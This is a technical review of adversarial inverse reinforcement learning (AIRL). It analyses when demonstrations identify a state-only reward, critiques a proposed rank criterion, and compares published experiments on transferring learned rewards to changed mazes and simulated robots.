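In the three-state example, every row of T_a − T_b is (0.25, −0.25, 0). The vector (0, 0, 1) is in this matrix's kernel but is not constant, so the condition fails. If Theorem 5.1 assumed this condition instead of decomposability, its proof would work, because f would have to be constant.

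### When linked states are enough

Cao and colleagues also keep a version of the original condition, which they call reward-decomposability. It requires all states to be linked, but the actions that lead to two linked states may be the same or different.

Reward-decomposability is the exact condition in two cases, one of which is deterministic dynamics. In that case, each row of T_a − T_a₀ is either all zeros or has a 1 at one successor and a −1 at another, so w must be equal at states linked in one step (successors of the same state).

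The other case is an environment where each state with m possible successors has m actions whose probability distributions over those successors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the average of w is c under all m actions. Then w − c averages to zero under m independent distributions on m states, which is possible only if w equals c at each of them. Random outcomes therefore give the same equalities as deterministic ones.

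The three-state environment has three successors but only two actions. A third action with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 would make storms more likely, and the demonstrator's use of it would reveal the reward of state 3. The possible transitions, and so the links, would stay the same.

This requirement is sufficient but not necessary, because equations from different states can together make up for having too few actions in each state. For example, in an environment with 16 states and 4 actions, where any state can follow any other, each state has far fewer actions than successors. But each state allows three comparisons with the reference action, which gives 16 × 3 = 48 equations. The unknown w has 16 values, and setting one of them to zero removes the harmless constant and leaves 15 unknowns. If the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the equations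 almost surely force those 15 values to zero. Even two actions would usually be enough, since they give 16 equations.

The same count shows how restrictive the state-only assumption is. A policy in this environment consists of 48 independent numbers, while a state-only reward has only 15 numbers that matter. Most policies therefore fit no state-only reward, and a long enough record can refute the assumption.

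### Structured environments

Counting equations is of little use in an environment with structure. The three-state example has three equations for two unknowns, but the equations are identical because the agent cannot influence part of the state. This is a common feature of real tasks.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its own previous value, and not on the action or the rest of the state. Examples are the weather for a delivery robot and market prices for a small trader. The paper shows that when such a variable exists, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward, even up to a constant, because a bonus for sunshine, for example, adds the same amount to every policy's return. Any function of the weather alone has the same expected value after every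 action, so it lies in the kernel.

The decomposability condition can hold even when this happens. Suppose the robot's position changes deterministically and all positions are linked, while the weather is randomly sunny or rainy at each step, whatever it was before. All combinations of position and weather are then linked, but the reward for sunshine is still unidentified. A randomly generated environment almost never has an exogenous variable like the weather, so success in random environments is weak evidence that a structured one will meet the exact condition.

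The missing information is harmless as long as the variable remains exogenous in the target environment. It matters if the robot moves to a site with covered walkways, where its route determines whether it gets wet. Rawat and Rust likewise note that some predictions about changed environments are identified even when the reward is not.

An environment can also satisfy the condition so narrowly that the result is useless in practice. In the three-state example, changing only the probabilities of action b in state 1 from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.25, 0.49 and 0.26 makes storms slightly more likely after b than after a, and the condition then holds. But each unit of reward in state 3 changes the log-odds in state 1 by only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Even if everything else were known exactly, estimating that reward with a standard error of 1 would take about 50,000 recorded choices in state 1.

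When transition probabilities are estimated, small sampling errors can make identical rows look different, so an environment that fails the condition may appear to pass. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a rank condition of this kind holds for the true dynamics if the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the estimates is large enough compared with the estimation error.

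### A score that depends on chance

The exact condition describes what the demonstrations contain. AIRL has a separate problem with random transitions. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the best score is log π_E(a|s), which does not depend on the next state s′. AIRL's score, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), cannot equal this for every possible outcome of an action unless h is the same at all of them.

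In the three-state example, either action can lead to any state, so h would have to be constant. The score would then be the same for both actions, so AIRL could exactly fit only a demonstrator who chooses each action half the time.

Fu and colleagues suggest that in random environments the score is a single-sample estimate of the soft advantage. This is correct in the sense that, if g is the true reward and h is the soft value function, the score averaged over next states equals the soft advantage. An unbiased estimate is good enough for training the policy, since reinforcement learning averages over outcomes.

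It is not good enough for training the discriminator, because logistic regression penalises every departure of the score from its ideal value, including departures that average to zero. Kang derives the same effect for squared errors. If a method fits values by comparing them with one sampled next state, its expected squared error is the true squared error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. More data does not remove the extra term, so the method is biased towards value functions that vary too little.

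The three-state example with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0 shows the size of the effect. The discriminator's loss here is the sum of its losses on one demonstrated transition and one from the learner. When the learner already matches the demonstrator, the true reward and value function give a loss about 0.045 above the minimum. A constant score, which contains no information about the task, gives a loss only 0.003 above the minimum, so minimizing the loss favors the constant score over the true reward and value function.

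The best score of AIRL's form is slightly better than a constant. Because the choices are nearly even, logistic regression behaves almost like least squares and sets γh(s′) to the average log-probability of the actions that led to s′, up to a constant. About two-thirds of arrivals in state 1 follow action a, compared with one-third in state 2. The difference in γh between the two states is therefore only a third of the difference in log-probability between the actions, or 0.225/3 = 0.075. This makes h only 0.083 higher in state 1 than in state 2, while the true soft values differ by 1.

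A policy trained on such a weak score chooses more evenly than the demonstrator and visits state 1 less often, so the discriminator raises the score of state 1. If the policy and discriminator are repeatedly optimized against each other, they reach equilibrium when g is about 0.15 higher in state 1 than in state 2. The sign is right, but the difference should be 1. At this equilibrium, the learner chooses action a about 51 per cent of the time, instead of 56. AIRL also places the reward of state 3 halfway between those of states 1 and 2, although the demonstrations contain no information about it.

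These transitions are very noisy, and the distortion shrinks as the outcomes of each action become more alike in value. econirl's *AIRL*, a documentation page for an econometrics package, reports a test with 16 states, 4 actions and a state-only reward. The discriminator uses the sampled next state, and the policy step uses the expected value of h. With 24,000 observations, the normalised reward error was about 10 per cent, and the learned policy differed from the true one by 0.006 in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 1. The reward was a weighted sum of four known features, which leaves much less room for error than a free value for every state. The page also reports small losses after a change in the transitions, but these were measured with the old policy, so they do not test whether the reward transfers.

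Fu and colleagues report recovering the true reward in random environments of the same size. They describe the transition matrices only as randomly drawn, so it is hard to judge how severe the misfit was.

### Using the expected next value

The natural repair is to replace h(s′) with its expected value, which gives the score

f(s,a) = g(s) + γE[h(s′)|s,a] − h(s).

When g is the true reward and h is the soft value function, this equals the soft advantage exactly, whichever next state occurs. This removes the misfit, but the program now needs a model of the transition probabilities, which AIRL was designed to do without.

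Kang points out that this repair makes the right answer representable but does not make it unique. Let Δ be the error in h and δ the error in g, as in the proof for deterministic dynamics. Setting the score equal to the advantage leaves

δ(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′)|s,a] for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of Δ must not depend on it either. This is the equation that w had to satisfy. Kang calls the requirement that only constants solve this equation a completeness condition, which is the same as Cao and colleagues' kernel condition. If the condition holds, g equals the true reward up to a constant, as under deterministic dynamics. Recovery in a random environment therefore needs the corrected score, the exact condition, a state-only reward and successful training.

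In *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) implemented the corrected score. They trained a group of neural networks to predict a probability distribution over the next state, then used the predictions to compute the expected shaping term. They also bounded the loss in performance caused by errors in this model and showed that it vanishes as the errors do. On simulated robots with random transitions, their method outperformed earlier ones. On deterministic versions, it was competitive and needed less experience. The model also generates artificial trajectories for training the policy, so some of the improvement may come from this extra training data rather than the new score.

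Zhan and colleagues use a reward term that depends on the action as well as the state. This suits imitation, but it brings back the full shaping ambiguity, so the method does not ensure that the reward term is the true reward. By their invariance theorem, the shaped reward and the reward term have the same soft-optimal policy under all dynamics, but only if the program recomputes the expectation for each environment.

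In an environment small enough for a table, we can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities from counts and solve the linear equations for v, without using the sampled score or adversarial training. If no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. The remaining errors measure how badly the state-only assumption fits the demonstrator.

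## The proposal to replace decomposability with a rank criterion

Users of AIRL rarely know the transition probabilities of the source environment, so they can seldom check the decomposability condition or the exact condition of Cao and colleagues. Several later papers found that AIRL's rewards transferred badly, and some attributed this to the decomposability condition being too idealised. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) reply that decomposability is only a technical assumption. They replace it with a condition on the rank of a single matrix and argue that almost all large environments meet this condition. If they are right, the bad transfer must have another cause.

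### One equation for each state

The proposal starts from the equation in the proof of Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1. Let b(s) = r′(s) − r(s) be the error in the learned reward. If the learned and true rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, some function f of the state satisfies

b(s) = γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) f(s′) − f(s) for every action a.

Zhang and colleagues average this equation over the actions, weighting each action by the probability that the optimal policy chooses it. Let P(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) T(s′|s,a) be the averaged transition matrix and I the identity matrix. There is now one equation per state, and together they read

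b = (γP − I) f.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent. Each row of P sums to 1, so P − I multiplies every constant vector to zero, and its rank is at most |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. If the rank is exactly |S| − 1, constant vectors are the only ones that P − I multiplies to zero. Zhang and colleagues let γ approach 1 and conclude that f must then be constant. The learned reward would equal the true one plus a constant, and would be disentangled for all dynamics. Their criterion is therefore

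rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had introduced the criterion a few months earlier in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They conceded that nobody can test it when the dynamics are unknown, but expected it to hold in practice because real data are too irregular to contain exact linear relationships. The later paper replaces this informal argument with random matrix theory.

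### A randomly drawn environment

Since P is unknown, Zhang and colleagues treat it as random. For each state, they draw |S| numbers independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and divide each by their sum to get the transition probabilities. These probabilities follow a flat Dirichlet distribution, which is uniform over all possible lists of probabilities. With three states, for example, draws of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would give transition probabilities of 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5.

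They then study the singular values of P − I, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. They state in Theorem 2 that one singular value is exactly zero and that, with high probability, all the others lie within about |S|^(−1/4) of 1. This distance is 0.18 for 900 states and 0.14 for 2,500. Simulations at both sizes showed the same pattern.

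This result arises because the random matrix P has 1/|S| in every position, plus noise. Without the noise, P − I would have one singular value of 0 and all the rest equal to 1. The noise in each entry is about 1/|S| in size, and much of it cancels, so it can stretch a vector by a factor of only about 2/√|S|. It can't move any singular value by more than this amount, which is about 0.07 for 900 states and 0.04 for 2,500. Chafaï (2007), in *The Dirichlet Markov Ensemble*, had already found the distribution of the singular values of P itself in this model, which has the same 1/√|S| scale.

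Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem to environments with a few known obstacles. A state near an obstacle can transition to only a fraction ω of the states, and its nonzero transition probabilities follow the flat Dirichlet distribution. The theorem still holds if the number of such states stays fixed or grows very slowly with |S|, a restriction on prior information that Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation of their theory. In simulations of a maze with one or two barriers, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers became wider.

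### The error is also unknown

As stated, the theorem requires γP − I to have rank |S| − 1, which is impossible for γ below 1. Suppose (γP − I)x = 0, so that x = γPx. In the state where x is largest in absolute value, x equals γ times an average of its values. That average cannot exceed the largest value in absolute terms, and γ is below 1, so x must be zero everywhere. The matrix is therefore invertible, with rank |S|. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies constant vectors by −0.01 instead of by zero.

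Setting γ to 1 removes this difficulty, but a more serious one remains: when b is unknown, the averaged equation does not force f to be constant, because any function f satisfies it for some b. If b were known, a rank of |S| − 1 would determine f up to a constant. But b is the error in the learned reward, which the theorem is meant to control. Zhang and colleagues solve (γP − I)f = 0, which covers only the case where b is zero and the learned reward is already exact.

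Averaging the equations removes this information. A state with four actions gives four equations containing the same unknown b(s). Subtracting one from another eliminates b(s), which is how the exact condition constrains f. Averaging leaves only one equation for that state, so b(s) can no longer be eliminated this way. The random model also lacks this information, because it draws P directly without specifying what each action does.

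In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the optimal policy has a single best action in each state. P then contains only the transitions of those actions, so it leaves out the alternatives that would reveal the reward. Their starting equation would also no longer follow, because two rewards can share a best action in every state even when their Q values differ by more than a function of the state.

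### What the rank of P − I measures

By a standard result on Markov chains, |S| minus the rank of P − I is the number of separate closed groups of states, meaning groups that the demonstrator can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. The criterion therefore holds exactly when there is only one such group. It concerns where the demonstrator ends up and has little to do with what can be learned from its choices.

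The single-action example of Cao and colleagues shows the difference. If the action leads to each of three states with probability 1/3, the states form one closed group. P − I then has rank 2 and the criterion holds, although the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

The chequerboard grid also passes, because the agent can get from any square to any other. Yet a reward that is too high on black squares and too low on white ones still fits the demonstrations. Cao and colleagues' proof for periodic environments shows that this failure is common. If the agent must visit groups of states in a fixed order, adding c to the reward in one group and subtracting c/γ in the next leaves its behaviour unchanged. For example, if the state records the day of the week, a bonus of c on Mondays and a penalty of c/γ on Tuesdays cancel out regardless of what the agent does.

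The criterion can also reject environments that do identify the reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three states. The middle state leads to each of the three with probability 1/3, and the agent can never leave either of the other two. All the states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 because those two states each form a closed group. The paper concludes that AIRL cannot recover a disentangled reward there. Whether this is true depends on the actions, which P does not show.

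The robot at the fork between two doors has the same pattern of transitions if it can also wait there. With γ = 0.5 and rewards of 1 at the fork and in the charging room and 0 in the empty room, the soft-optimal robot goes left 32 per cent of the time, goes right 12 per cent and waits 56 per cent. The log-odds of going left against going right are 1, so the soft value of the charging room is 1/0.5 = 2 higher than that of the empty room. The log-odds of waiting against going right are 1.57, so the soft value of the fork is 3.14 higher than that of the empty room. These values recover the true rewards up to a constant, although the criterion fails.

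### The same rank for a different matrix

The exact condition of Cao and colleagues is also a rank criterion, but it keeps each action's transition matrix separate. It holds when the differences T_a − T_a₀, stacked vertically, form a matrix of rank |S| − 1.

| Environment | Required rank | Rank of P − I | Rank of stacked differences | Reward identified up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, one action | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
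| Three states with an uncontrollable storm | 2 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Chequerboard with n squares | n − 1 | n − 1 | n − 2 | No |
| Fork with the option of waiting | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar rank test for two demonstrators in different environments. The unknowns are the two value functions and the weights of the features that make up the reward, and the matrix has a separate block of rows for each action.

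The rank of P − I is also no easier to check than decomposability. A soft-optimal demonstrator sometimes takes every action, so the number of closed groups, and hence the rank, depends only on which transitions are possible, as does decomposability. In a maze with deterministic moves, both can be checked from a map of the walls, but only decomposability shows whether the reward is identified.

### Jumping anywhere in one step

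In the Dirichlet model, every state can lead to every other state in a single step. This alone guarantees that P − I has rank |S| − 1, whatever the size of the environment. If Px = x, then the largest entry of x is a weighted average of all the entries, with positive weights, so all the entries must be equal. Random matrix theory is needed only to show how far the other singular values are from zero.

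Physical environments are sparse. On a grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay, it can reach at most five squares in one step. For a grid of 2,500 squares, ω would be 0.002 in every row, but the obstacle theorem keeps ω fixed as the environment grows and allows only a few such rows.

The singular values of a grid are quite different from those in the model. On a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around, with a demonstrator who moves in each of the four directions with equal probability, the nonzero singular values of P − I run from 0.004 to 2 instead of clustering near 1. The value of 2 belongs to the pattern that is +1 on black squares and −1 on white ones. An error with this pattern cannot be detected from demonstrations on such a grid, yet by the reasoning of Zhang and colleagues it would be the most secure direction, because its singular value is furthest from zero.

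Bordenave, Caputo and Chafaï (2008), in *Circular Law Theorem for Random Markov Matrices*, show that nearly all the eigenvalues of P in the dense model shrink in proportion to 1/√|S| for a broad class of distributions, not just the exponential. In a large environment of this kind, the next state is almost independent of the current one. The dense model is therefore a poor model of a robot, whose position after one step depends strongly on where it started.

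### What remains of the proposal

The conclusion that a random environment identifies the reward is nearly right, but it follows from the earlier count of equations, which requires a separate random matrix for each action. In a large, dense environment, however, the demonstrations contain very little information about the reward.

Suppose there are 2,500 states and two actions, rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across states, and γ is close to 1. The average value of the next state typically differs between the two actions by only √2/√2500 ≈ 0.028, so the demonstrator picks the better action about 50.7 per cent of the time. In any one state, an observer would need around 5,000 recorded choices to reduce the standard error of the log-odds to the size of this difference. Averaging over thousands of possible next states brings the singular values of P − I close to 1 and also makes the actions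 almost indistinguishable.

Cao and colleagues recommend using singular values to judge how robust estimates will be. They take the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest, since the smallest is always zero because of the constants. Zhang and colleagues compute something similar, but the relevant matrix is the one that compares actions.

The dense model is also a poor fit for AIRL because the model's transitions are random and AIRL's score depends on the sampled next state. The published abstract of Zhan and colleagues (2026) still describes the existing theory as inapplicable in stochastic environments.

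Zhang and colleagues set aside the environment as a cause of bad transfer and attribute it instead to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm, reporting experiments to support this. Those experiments do not depend on the rank argument and may well identify a real cause. But a reward learned in a maze or on a simulated robot can still transfer badly because the true reward could not be identified from the source environment.

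## How well learned rewards have transferred in experiments

A transfer experiment has four steps.

1. Learn a reward from demonstrations in the source environment.
2. Freeze the reward.
3. Train a new policy on the frozen reward in the target environment, without further demonstrations.
4. Score the new policy by the true reward, which the learner never saw.

A low score may mean that the learned reward is wrong, or that the reinforcement learning algorithm in step 3 failed to find a good policy for a correct reward. To tell which, experimenters use the same algorithm to train another policy in the target environment on the true reward. If the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, the two policies should score about the same, at least when episodes have a fixed length. Many experiments also run the imitating policy from the source environment in the target environment without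 retraining it. If that policy still does well, the change in environment was too small to test whether the reward transfers.

### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earns 1 for acting in state 0 and nothing elsewhere. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when it learned a state-only reward, but recovered a shaped advantage when it learned a state-action reward. They then drew a new transition matrix and trained a new policy on each learned reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while the one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

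This test matches the theory more closely than the paper's other tests because the true reward depends only on the state. It is also easy to pass. A learned reward of 0.1 in state 0 and zero elsewhere would have the same strictly optimal policy as the true reward, although the soft value iteration used here would follow that policy less closely than it would under the true reward.

Their other two tests use simulated physics. In the shifted maze, a point mass has to reach a goal behind a wall, which it must pass on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target. In the other test, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and the target environment shrinks and disables its two front legs. Disabling a leg makes its joints about 150 times harder to move (Arnob, 2020, *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The intact ant runs sideways, but the disabled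 one has to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, so copying the old gait does not work.

The table gives average true returns in the target environments over five runs. Higher is better.

| What carries over from the source | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state-action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
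| GAN-GCL reward, state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, not retrained | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Nothing (trained on the true reward) | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The two AIRL rows provide the best evidence for the state-only restriction, since the learning method, the demonstrations and the retraining algorithm are the same in both. In the maze, an agent trained on the state-action reward heads for the passage that is now blocked and scores about the same as the old GAIL policy. The three-state example predicts this failure. GAN-GCL, the earlier method that classifies whole trajectories, fails even with a state-only reward. Fu and colleagues note that it learns poorly even in the source environment, so the restriction helps only if the method can learn a reward at all.

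"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the behaviour learned from state-only rewards as optimal or near-optimal. That is fair for the maze, where the state-only reward closes 98 per cent of the performance gap between the old policy and one trained on the true reward, but for the ant it closes only 51 per cent. The paper doesn't report how much the five runs varied for either task.

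When the environment stayed the same, AIRL scored lower with a state-only reward than with a state-action reward. Its score fell by about half on Half-Cheetah and by less on two other tasks, from 1,239 to 1,089 on the intact ant and from −204.7 to −221.5 on the pendulum. Users therefore had to choose between better imitation and better transfer.

### Empowerment and the missing torque penalty

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both physical tests and added a method of their own based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next. The empowerment of a state is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's action and the next state, so it is low where every action has the same result. Their method keeps AIRL's discriminator but uses an estimate of empowerment as the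 shaping term's potential, instead of a freely learned function. It also adds a term to the policy's training objective that encourages the policy to seek empowerment. The reward term depends on both state and action.

| Reward used in the target | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.5 ± 27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.1 ± 14.4 |
| Empowerment method, state-action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.4 ± 43.2 |
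| True reward | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.7 ± 14.4 |

These are means and standard deviations over five trials. The state-only AIRL reward again beats the state-action one, which replicates the main finding of Fu and colleagues. For the ant, the state-only reward again reaches about 41 per cent of the score obtained with the true reward. In the maze, the two differ by a clear gap of about 3 points, compared with 0.4 in the original. Both groups trained on the true reward with the same algorithm, TRPO, yet their scores differ considerably (−8.45 and −4.98 in the maze), so scores can be safely compared only within a paper.

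Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the ant did poorly because a state-only reward cannot include a penalty for large torques, as rewards for walking and running usually do. Without the penalty, the ant moves violently and sometimes flips over after a few steps. If they are right, the ant was not a proper test of the recovery theorem, because its true reward depends on the action and the theorem covers only state-only rewards.

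Letting the reward depend on the action is not enough to fix this, since ordinary AIRL with a state-action reward did worst of all. Empowerment must account for some of the improvement, but the theoretical reason is unclear. With deterministic dynamics, the formula of Cao and colleagues allows only one state-action reward for each choice of potential. If the potential is empowerment, that reward equals the true one up to a constant only if empowerment equals the soft value function up to a constant. In the maze, empowerment is lower against a wall than in the open, wherever the goal is, so there is no reason to expect it to match the soft value function. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that seeking empowerment stops the policy from settling too early on a narrow copy of the demonstrations. The discriminator would then be trained on a wider range of behaviour and learn a more general reward.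 They did not test a state-only reward with empowerment, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the action term.

In the same paper, imitation scores were a poor guide to transfer. On the intact ant in the source environment, state-only AIRL scored only 271 at imitation, against 646 with a state-action reward and 935 for the expert. But the state-only reward transferred almost four times as well as the state-action reward.

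### A different optimiser and a higher ceiling

TRPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns only from steps taken by the current policy. Arnob replaced it with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores past steps in a buffer and reuses them. SAC also maximises reward plus entropy, which suits a theory based on soft-optimal behaviour. Arnob used a state-only reward and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

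In the transfer tests, the agent completed the shifted maze, but its performance varied greatly between runs. The method failed altogether on the disabled ant. Arnob is reluctant to blame the reward and suggests that the leg sizes in this task may have favoured the original method. Testing that explanation would require more body shapes.

Two further experiments show that retraining caused part of the shortfall in the maze. Arnob started retraining from the policy learned in the source environment, which explored little. When an already trained agent acted for up to 100 steps before the learner took over, the learner started from more varied positions, and its scores rose and became more consistent. Building the policy from eight smaller networks also made scores more consistent. Neither change affects the reward, so an imperfect reward cannot explain all of the original shortfall. The ant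 still failed with the eight-network policy.

Arnob also trained SAC on the true rewards. In the two mazes it scored about −7.3 and −7.4, close to the −8.45 that Fu and colleagues obtained with TRPO. But on the disabled ant it scored 1,089, where they had obtained 315.5. Some of this difference may come from the length of training or the version of the simulator, but a disabled ant can clearly do better than 315.5. The original transfer score of 130.3 is only 12 per cent of the SAC score. Whether AIRL's reward accounts for that gap is unknown, because nobody in either study trained SAC on the reward learned with TRPO.

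How much state-only rewards hurt imitation may also depend on the algorithm. Arnob got the best imitation from a state-only reward, and on Half-Cheetah and the intact ant it performed about as well as a leading imitation method after two million steps. The weaker imitation with state-only rewards in the original paper may therefore be partly due to TRPO.

### Other methods and a direct measure of rewards

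Several later methods also aim for reusable rewards. *f-IRL* matches the states the learner visits to those the expert visits, and produces a stationary reward, which doesn't change as the policy changes. It can work from a description of where the expert should spend its time, without any recorded behaviour. On simulated robots, it needs fewer demonstrations and fewer steps in the environment than earlier methods. This efficiency is useful in the source environment, but it isn't evidence that the reward will work under new dynamics.

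Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) combined off-policy data with distribution matching in *OPIRL*. They report that their reward generalises to changed dynamics in tasks where earlier methods tend to fail, again with far fewer interactions. A later comparison, described below, was less favourable.

*BC-IRL* (2023) finds that earlier methods also overfit, giving high rewards around the demonstrations without capturing the task. A discriminator can overfit in this way even if the dynamics never change, because it is trained only on states that the demonstrator or the learner visits. The new method adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations more closely. In difficult generalisation tests, its success rate was more than twice that of the baselines. The recovery theorem does not address this problem, because it assumes demonstrations that cover every possible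 transition.

Rewards can also be compared without training a policy on them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) does this with a distance called EPIC, which removes potential shaping from both rewards and then measures how well they correlate over a sample of transitions. The paper tracks EPIC and two other distances while a reward is being learned in the point-mass maze. It also trains a policy on each saved copy of the reward and measures the loss in true return. For AIRL, the state-only reward does better on some of these measurements and the state-action reward does better on others. If the theorem's premises held and training reached its optimum, the state-only reward should do better on all of them.

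This kind of distance avoids the problem of a weak optimiser, but its value depends on which transitions are sampled. Two rewards may differ greatly in states that no sensible policy visits, or agree almost everywhere except in the one state where the choice of action matters.

### Learning with PPO and retraining with SAC

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates the reward from the optimiser. They used two algorithms, SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy successor to TRPO, and tried both in each role. This gives four combinations, which they tested on five transfers with five random seeds each:

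- from a maze with the passage on the right to one with it on the left;
- from the right-hand maze to a more complicated maze, PointMaze-Multi;
- from another complicated maze, PointMaze-Double, to PointMaze-Multi;
- from the intact ant to the disabled ant;
- from the intact ant to one with legs twice as long.

For comparison, they also tested OPIRL, a policy copied by behavioural cloning, a random policy, and SAC trained on the true reward.

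| Learns the reward | Retrains in the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | SAC | Close to SAC on the true reward in all five transfers |
| PPO | PPO | One of the two best methods in the right-to-left maze |
| SAC | SAC | Poor |
| SAC | PPO | Poor |

When SAC is used for retraining, rewards learned with PPO do much better than rewards learned with SAC, so the rewards learned with SAC must be worse. The retraining algorithm also matters, because SAC retrains better than PPO on rewards learned with PPO. Arnob's SAC-only results could reflect either effect. Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC also outperformed OPIRL in every transfer, despite Hoshino and colleagues' strong claims for OPIRL.

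If AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant, the two transfers to PointMaze-Multi should score about the same, even though their rewards came from different source mazes. The scores were indeed very similar. In the earlier *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same five transfers, Zhang and colleagues also checked that they had not just saved the reward at a lucky moment. They retrained on six copies of the reward saved over the last million steps of reward learning, and all six worked well.

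That paper also confirms that good imitation does not guarantee good transfer. On four simulated robots, AIRL with SAC learned to imitate much faster than AIRL with PPO and reached higher scores, close to the expert's, but the rewards it learned transferred badly. Imitation requires only that the whole score f be right for the source environment, regardless of how the learner divides it between g and h.

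As printed, the algorithm in both papers transfers log D − log(1 − D), the signal that trains the policy in the source environment, instead of the reward term g. This signal is zero everywhere at the end of a perfect run, and before that it depends on the old policy. The code probably used g, since the retrained agents did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. If so, the ant results are evidence against the torque explanation of Qureshi and colleagues, because a state-only reward without a torque penalty was good enough for SAC.

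### Why SAC might learn worse rewards

Zhang and colleagues first blamed the entropy term in SAC. They derived an extra term in the learned reward, γα times the expected log-probability of the next action, where α is SAC's entropy weight. This term depends on the source policy and therefore on the old dynamics. But the derivation assumes that entropy is part of the learner's objective and not the demonstrator's. They contrast their derivation with the theorem of Fu and colleagues, which they read as using the ordinary Bellman equation. The theorem's proof actually uses the soft Bellman equation. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal with the same entropy weight, the entropy terms appear on both sides of the equation and cancel.

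Even with PPO, AIRL rewards entropy through the −log π(a|s) in its training signal. SAC adds its own entropy bonus to this signal, so it counts entropy twice. In the two-action state used earlier, suppose the task ends after one choice and the demonstrator chooses with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With an additional entropy weight of 0.2, the learner settles at 0.76 and 0.24. In longer tasks, such a learner visits different states from the demonstrator, and g can absorb the mismatch. Consistent with this, SAC imitated the ant much better in one of Arnob's preliminary tests when it trained on the reward term alone, without −log π(a|s), although the comparison used only one random seed.

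In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues instead blame the variance of off-policy updates. Their argument concerns algorithms that weight each stored step by the probability of its action under the current policy, divided by the action's probability under the policy that took it. These weights can vary widely and make learning unstable. However, the SAC update that Arnob writes out contains no such weights, so their argument does not apply to the algorithm in the experiments.

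A simpler explanation is the buffer. In Arnob's algorithm, the discriminator also draws its examples of the learner's behaviour from the buffer, so it compares the demonstrations with a mixture of every policy since training began. Suppose the learner now follows the demonstrator's route exactly, but half of the buffer dates from when it never reached that route. The states on the route are then half as common in the buffer as in the demonstrations, so g can be too high there by log 2, just as when the learner visits a state too rarely. The saved reward then encourages the agent to follow the old route, which leads to a wall in the shifted maze. Fu and colleagues also reuse old trajectories, but only from the last 20 rounds. An experimenter could test this explanation by training the policy with SAC while giving the discriminator only the learner's recent steps.

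Whatever the cause, these experiments do not support the rank criterion that Zhang and colleagues propose in the same paper, because they never compare a source environment that meets the criterion with one that fails it. None of the transfer tests described here makes that comparison for the decomposability condition either. A direct test would be to learn rewards on the chequerboard grid with and without a square where the agent can wait, and then retrain on a grid where it can wait anywhere. According to the theory, the reward learned with the waiting square should transfer, but the one learned without it may not. The environment is small enough to solve exactly, so the optimiser would not affect the result.

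### Retraining without changing the environment

A saved reward can fail to train a new agent even in the environment where it was learned. Silue and colleagues trained new agents on rewards from AIRL and from their hybrid method without changing the dynamics. They used six standard control tasks, with ten runs each, and two-player poker. Both methods used unrestricted state-action scores, so the recovery theorem does not apply. The experiment still provides a control that most transfer studies lack. If a new policy cannot learn the original task from the saved reward, its failure in a changed environment is not evidence that the change caused the failure.

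In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. AIRL's saved reward strongly favoured pushing right and did not favour coasting in any state. A new agent trained on it never learned to build up momentum. The hybrid method's reward favoured each of the three actions in a sensible part of the state space, and new agents trained on it reached the goal.

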